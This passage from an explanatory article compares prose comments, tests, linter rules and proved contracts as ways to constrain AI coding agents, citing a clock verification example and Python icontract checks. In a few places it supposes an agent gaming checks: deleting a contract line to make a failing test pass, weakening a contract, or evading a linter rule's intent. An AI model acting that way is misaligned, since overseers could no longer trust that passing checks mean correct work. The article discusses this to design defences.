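  assert solved && Solves(A, x, b);
}
```

The routine resembles a test, but it has to hold for every invertible matrix, not just chosen ones. The verifier uses only the contract of `Solve`. That contract allows the solver to give up, so the proof fails and exposes this weakness.

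Naumchev and Meyer's own example worked in the same way. They wrote eight requirements for an existing clock program whose contract was visible but whose code was hidden. The verifier proved seven but couldn't prove that the hour stays the same while the seconds are below 59, because the contract didn't cover that case. They then wrote a new clock that met all eight requirements and added the day of the week to it in three steps. In each step, a failed proof first showed that the contract was incomplete. In the first two steps, another failed proof then showed that the code had to change. The last step needed only a new line in the contract.

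Even these careful requirements are too weak. None of the eight specifies what the hour should do when the seconds are at 59 but the minutes aren't, as at 10:30:59. A clock that jumped from 10:30:59 to 17:31:00 would satisfy them all. The program in the paper doesn't do this, but the proof wouldn't prevent a later version from doing it.

Naumchev and Meyer acknowledge other limits of the method. It excludes concurrent programs and non-functional requirements, such as limits on memory. They also had no way to check that a comment and its routine mean the same thing, so they proposed building tools to translate the formal part back into prose for a person to compare with the original. Today's models can easily produce such translations, though a model that misreads the contract could also translate it misleadingly.

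Newer systems still combine human approval with machine checking but divide the work differently. In the workflow Li and Wang describe, an agent writes ordinary Rust code, a tool translates it into Lean, and an engineer writes or approves the specification. Agarwal and colleagues use executable specifications, which are easier to approve because a person can try them on examples before anyone attempts a proof.

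The finite-element project is in Python, so its team would need to rewrite the solver to prove it correct in Dafny. A more realistic option is icontract, the Python library in which Zhang and Zhai wrote their postconditions. It checks contracts while the program runs:

```python
# HUMAN spec
# solve() accepts only sparse matrices.
# Reason: with a million unknowns, a dense matrix needs 8 TB of memory.
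@icontract.require(lambda A: scipy.sparse.issparse(A))
@icontract.ensure(lambda A, b, result: norm(A @ result - b) <= 1e-8 * norm(b))
def solve(A, b):
    ...
```

If an agent adds a dense branch inside `solve`, the first check still rejects every dense matrix before the branch can run. To make the failing test pass, the agent would have to delete a line directly below a protected comment, which a reviewer or a hook can easily detect. The checks run only when `solve` is called, and they don't limit its memory use, so the comment still has to cover that, preferably backed by a memory test.

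### The four forms compared

| Form | What it can express | Cost | Guarantee | Dependence on the model's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Anything, including reasons, style and intent | Minutes to write, plus upkeep by hand | None | Complete: the model must receive the rule, recognise when it applies and follow it |
| Test | Behaviour on chosen inputs, including memory use | Usually a few lines, plus running time | The code behaved correctly on those inputs | None for detecting a violation, but the agent must repair it properly |
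| Linter rule | Patterns in the source code, such as banned names and imports | A short program, plus time spent on false alarms | The pattern doesn't occur in the files checked | None for detection, but the agent can break the rule's intent in a form the linter doesn't recognise |
| Contract with proof | Relations between inputs and results, but not style, and memory use only with extra bookkeeping | Highest: a language with a verifier, a careful specification, and proofs that need repair when the code changes | The stated property holds for every permitted input, if the verifier and the proof's assumptions are sound | None for detection, but someone must check the contract's meaning and stop the agent from weakening it |
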